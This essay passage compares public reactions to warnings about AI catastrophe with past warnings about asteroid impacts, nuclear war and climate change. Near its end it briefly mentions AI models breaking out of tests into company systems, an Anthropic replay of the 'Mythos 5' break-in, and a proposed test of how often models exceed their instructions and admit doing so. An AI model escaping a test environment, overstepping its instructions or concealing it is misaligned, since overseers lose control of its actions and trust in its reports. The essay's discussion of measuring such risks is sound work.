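One explanation is that people forgive a near miss they can see. People can tell that a hurricane was dangerous even if it turns away at the last minute, but someone who hears a tornado siren and sees clear sky may conclude that the forecasters don't know what they are doing. By this reasoning, a warning about AI that didn't come true would damage trust least if its author had said beforehand what a near miss would look like.

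A sensible policy can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion in losses. It is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%. If the chance is 5% each time, 19 alarms out of 20 will be false on average, and people who judge each alarm separately will count those 19 precautions as mistakes, even though taking them was right every time.

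If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to look back on it. Anyone who reviews the history of such warnings will therefore find only ones that were false or are still pending, which makes that history poor evidence about the danger.

### Asteroids and the giggle factor

Scientists who studied asteroid impacts in the 1980s and 1990s were laughed at, and they called this the "giggle factor". People associated the idea that an asteroid could end civilisation with pulp fiction, and astronomers who raised it with officials risked looking foolish.

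Physical evidence of the danger from asteroids came before NASA's commitment to search for them. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported a layer of iridium, a metal rare on Earth but common in asteroids, in rock from the time when the dinosaurs died out. In 1991 researchers identified a crater of the right age in Mexico. In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched through telescopes as fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark scars roughly as wide as the Earth. That same month a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids that come near Earth. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of those more than a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal a few years late, and none of the asteroids it found is due to hit the Earth in the next century.

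In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison used craters and counts of asteroids to estimate the chance that an asteroid or comet would kill a large part of humanity within the next hundred years. They put it at about 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times smaller than Hubinger's 10% for AI, but a sceptic could check how they had reached it.

Asteroid scientists openly borrowed from science fiction. NASA's 1992 report on asteroid impacts named its proposed search the Spaceguard Survey, after a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out the same year NASA adopted its goal for finding asteroids. The films may have helped or made no difference, but they clearly didn't stop NASA from adopting the goal.

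Astronomers had false alarms too. In March 1998 one of them announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might come dangerously close in 2028, and colleagues ruled out a collision the next day. Embarrassed by the headlines, astronomers agreed to check one another's calculations before announcing them. In 1999 they adopted the Torino scale, which rates each object from 0 to 10 by its chance of hitting Earth and the damage it would do. The estimated chance of impact for an asteroid found in 2024 rose to about 3% in early 2025, then fell almost to zero after further observations, as astronomers had said was likely. Because they publish each revision, the public can see a false alarm as a normal result of measuring.

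AI has no equivalent of the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate the danger of asteroid impacts, because there is no agreed observation that would make people's estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, converge. AI companies publish risk thresholds and assessments for their own models, but they have a conflict of interest that astronomers rating asteroids don't have.

### Nuclear war on film

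Atomic bombs appeared in science fiction decades before they were built, in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Soon afterwards Leo Szilard, who had read Wells, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The destruction of Hiroshima in 1945 ended any doubt that such bombs were possible. Any similar demonstration that settled the argument about an AI takeover would itself be the catastrophe.

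About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, ABC's 1983 drama about the nuclear bombing of Kansas. People already knew that nuclear weapons existed, so the film is a test of whether a vivid portrayal can change what people think about a danger they already accept. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled people before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions on defence policy. But the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers thought more about nuclear war and were more inclined to say they would work to prevent it.

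The film had little effect on opinion for good reasons. Most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, and up to a million people had marched for disarmament in New York the year before. ABC also followed the film with a debate, so viewers heard the warning and the objections on the same evening. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, faced the conservative writer William F. Buckley and others who defended deterrence. Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success, which is fair if they mean that it held the country's attention.

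The most important viewer of *The Day After* may have been Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and it is impossible to know how much the film contributed.

Another film had a clearer effect on policy. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey, whom Reagan trusted, came back a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. A president who asked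 today whether an AI model could break out of a test and into a company's systems would also get a clear yes, but experts would disagree about whether one could kill everyone.

### Trends, precedents and opponents

Climate scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii since 1958, and the concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Experts on pandemics can cite those of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Nobody can cite an earlier case of machines taking control from people. METR measures a trend in the ability of AI systems, so a critic can accept all of its data and still deny that more capable systems are harder to control.

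A closer equivalent of the carbon dioxide record would be a standard test of control that an independent body repeats on each new model. It might measure how often a model exceeds its instructions when it has a chance to, and how often it admits this afterwards. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in produced figures of this kind, but only for one company's model and one incident.

Measuring a trend doesn't guarantee that people will agree about it, as American climate politics shows. Fossil fuel companies had money to lose from climate policy, and some of them paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science. No industry had a similar reason to dispute the danger from asteroids, which probably helped people stop laughing at warnings about them. AI is more like fossil fuels, since some of the world's richest companies sell it, although several of their leaders have also signed warnings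 about its risks.

Changing minds about asteroids also took time. NASA committed to searching for large asteroids eighteen years after the discovery of the iridium layer, and the danger stayed the same in the meantime. People who expect superintelligence by 2030 think they have about four years to change minds about AI.
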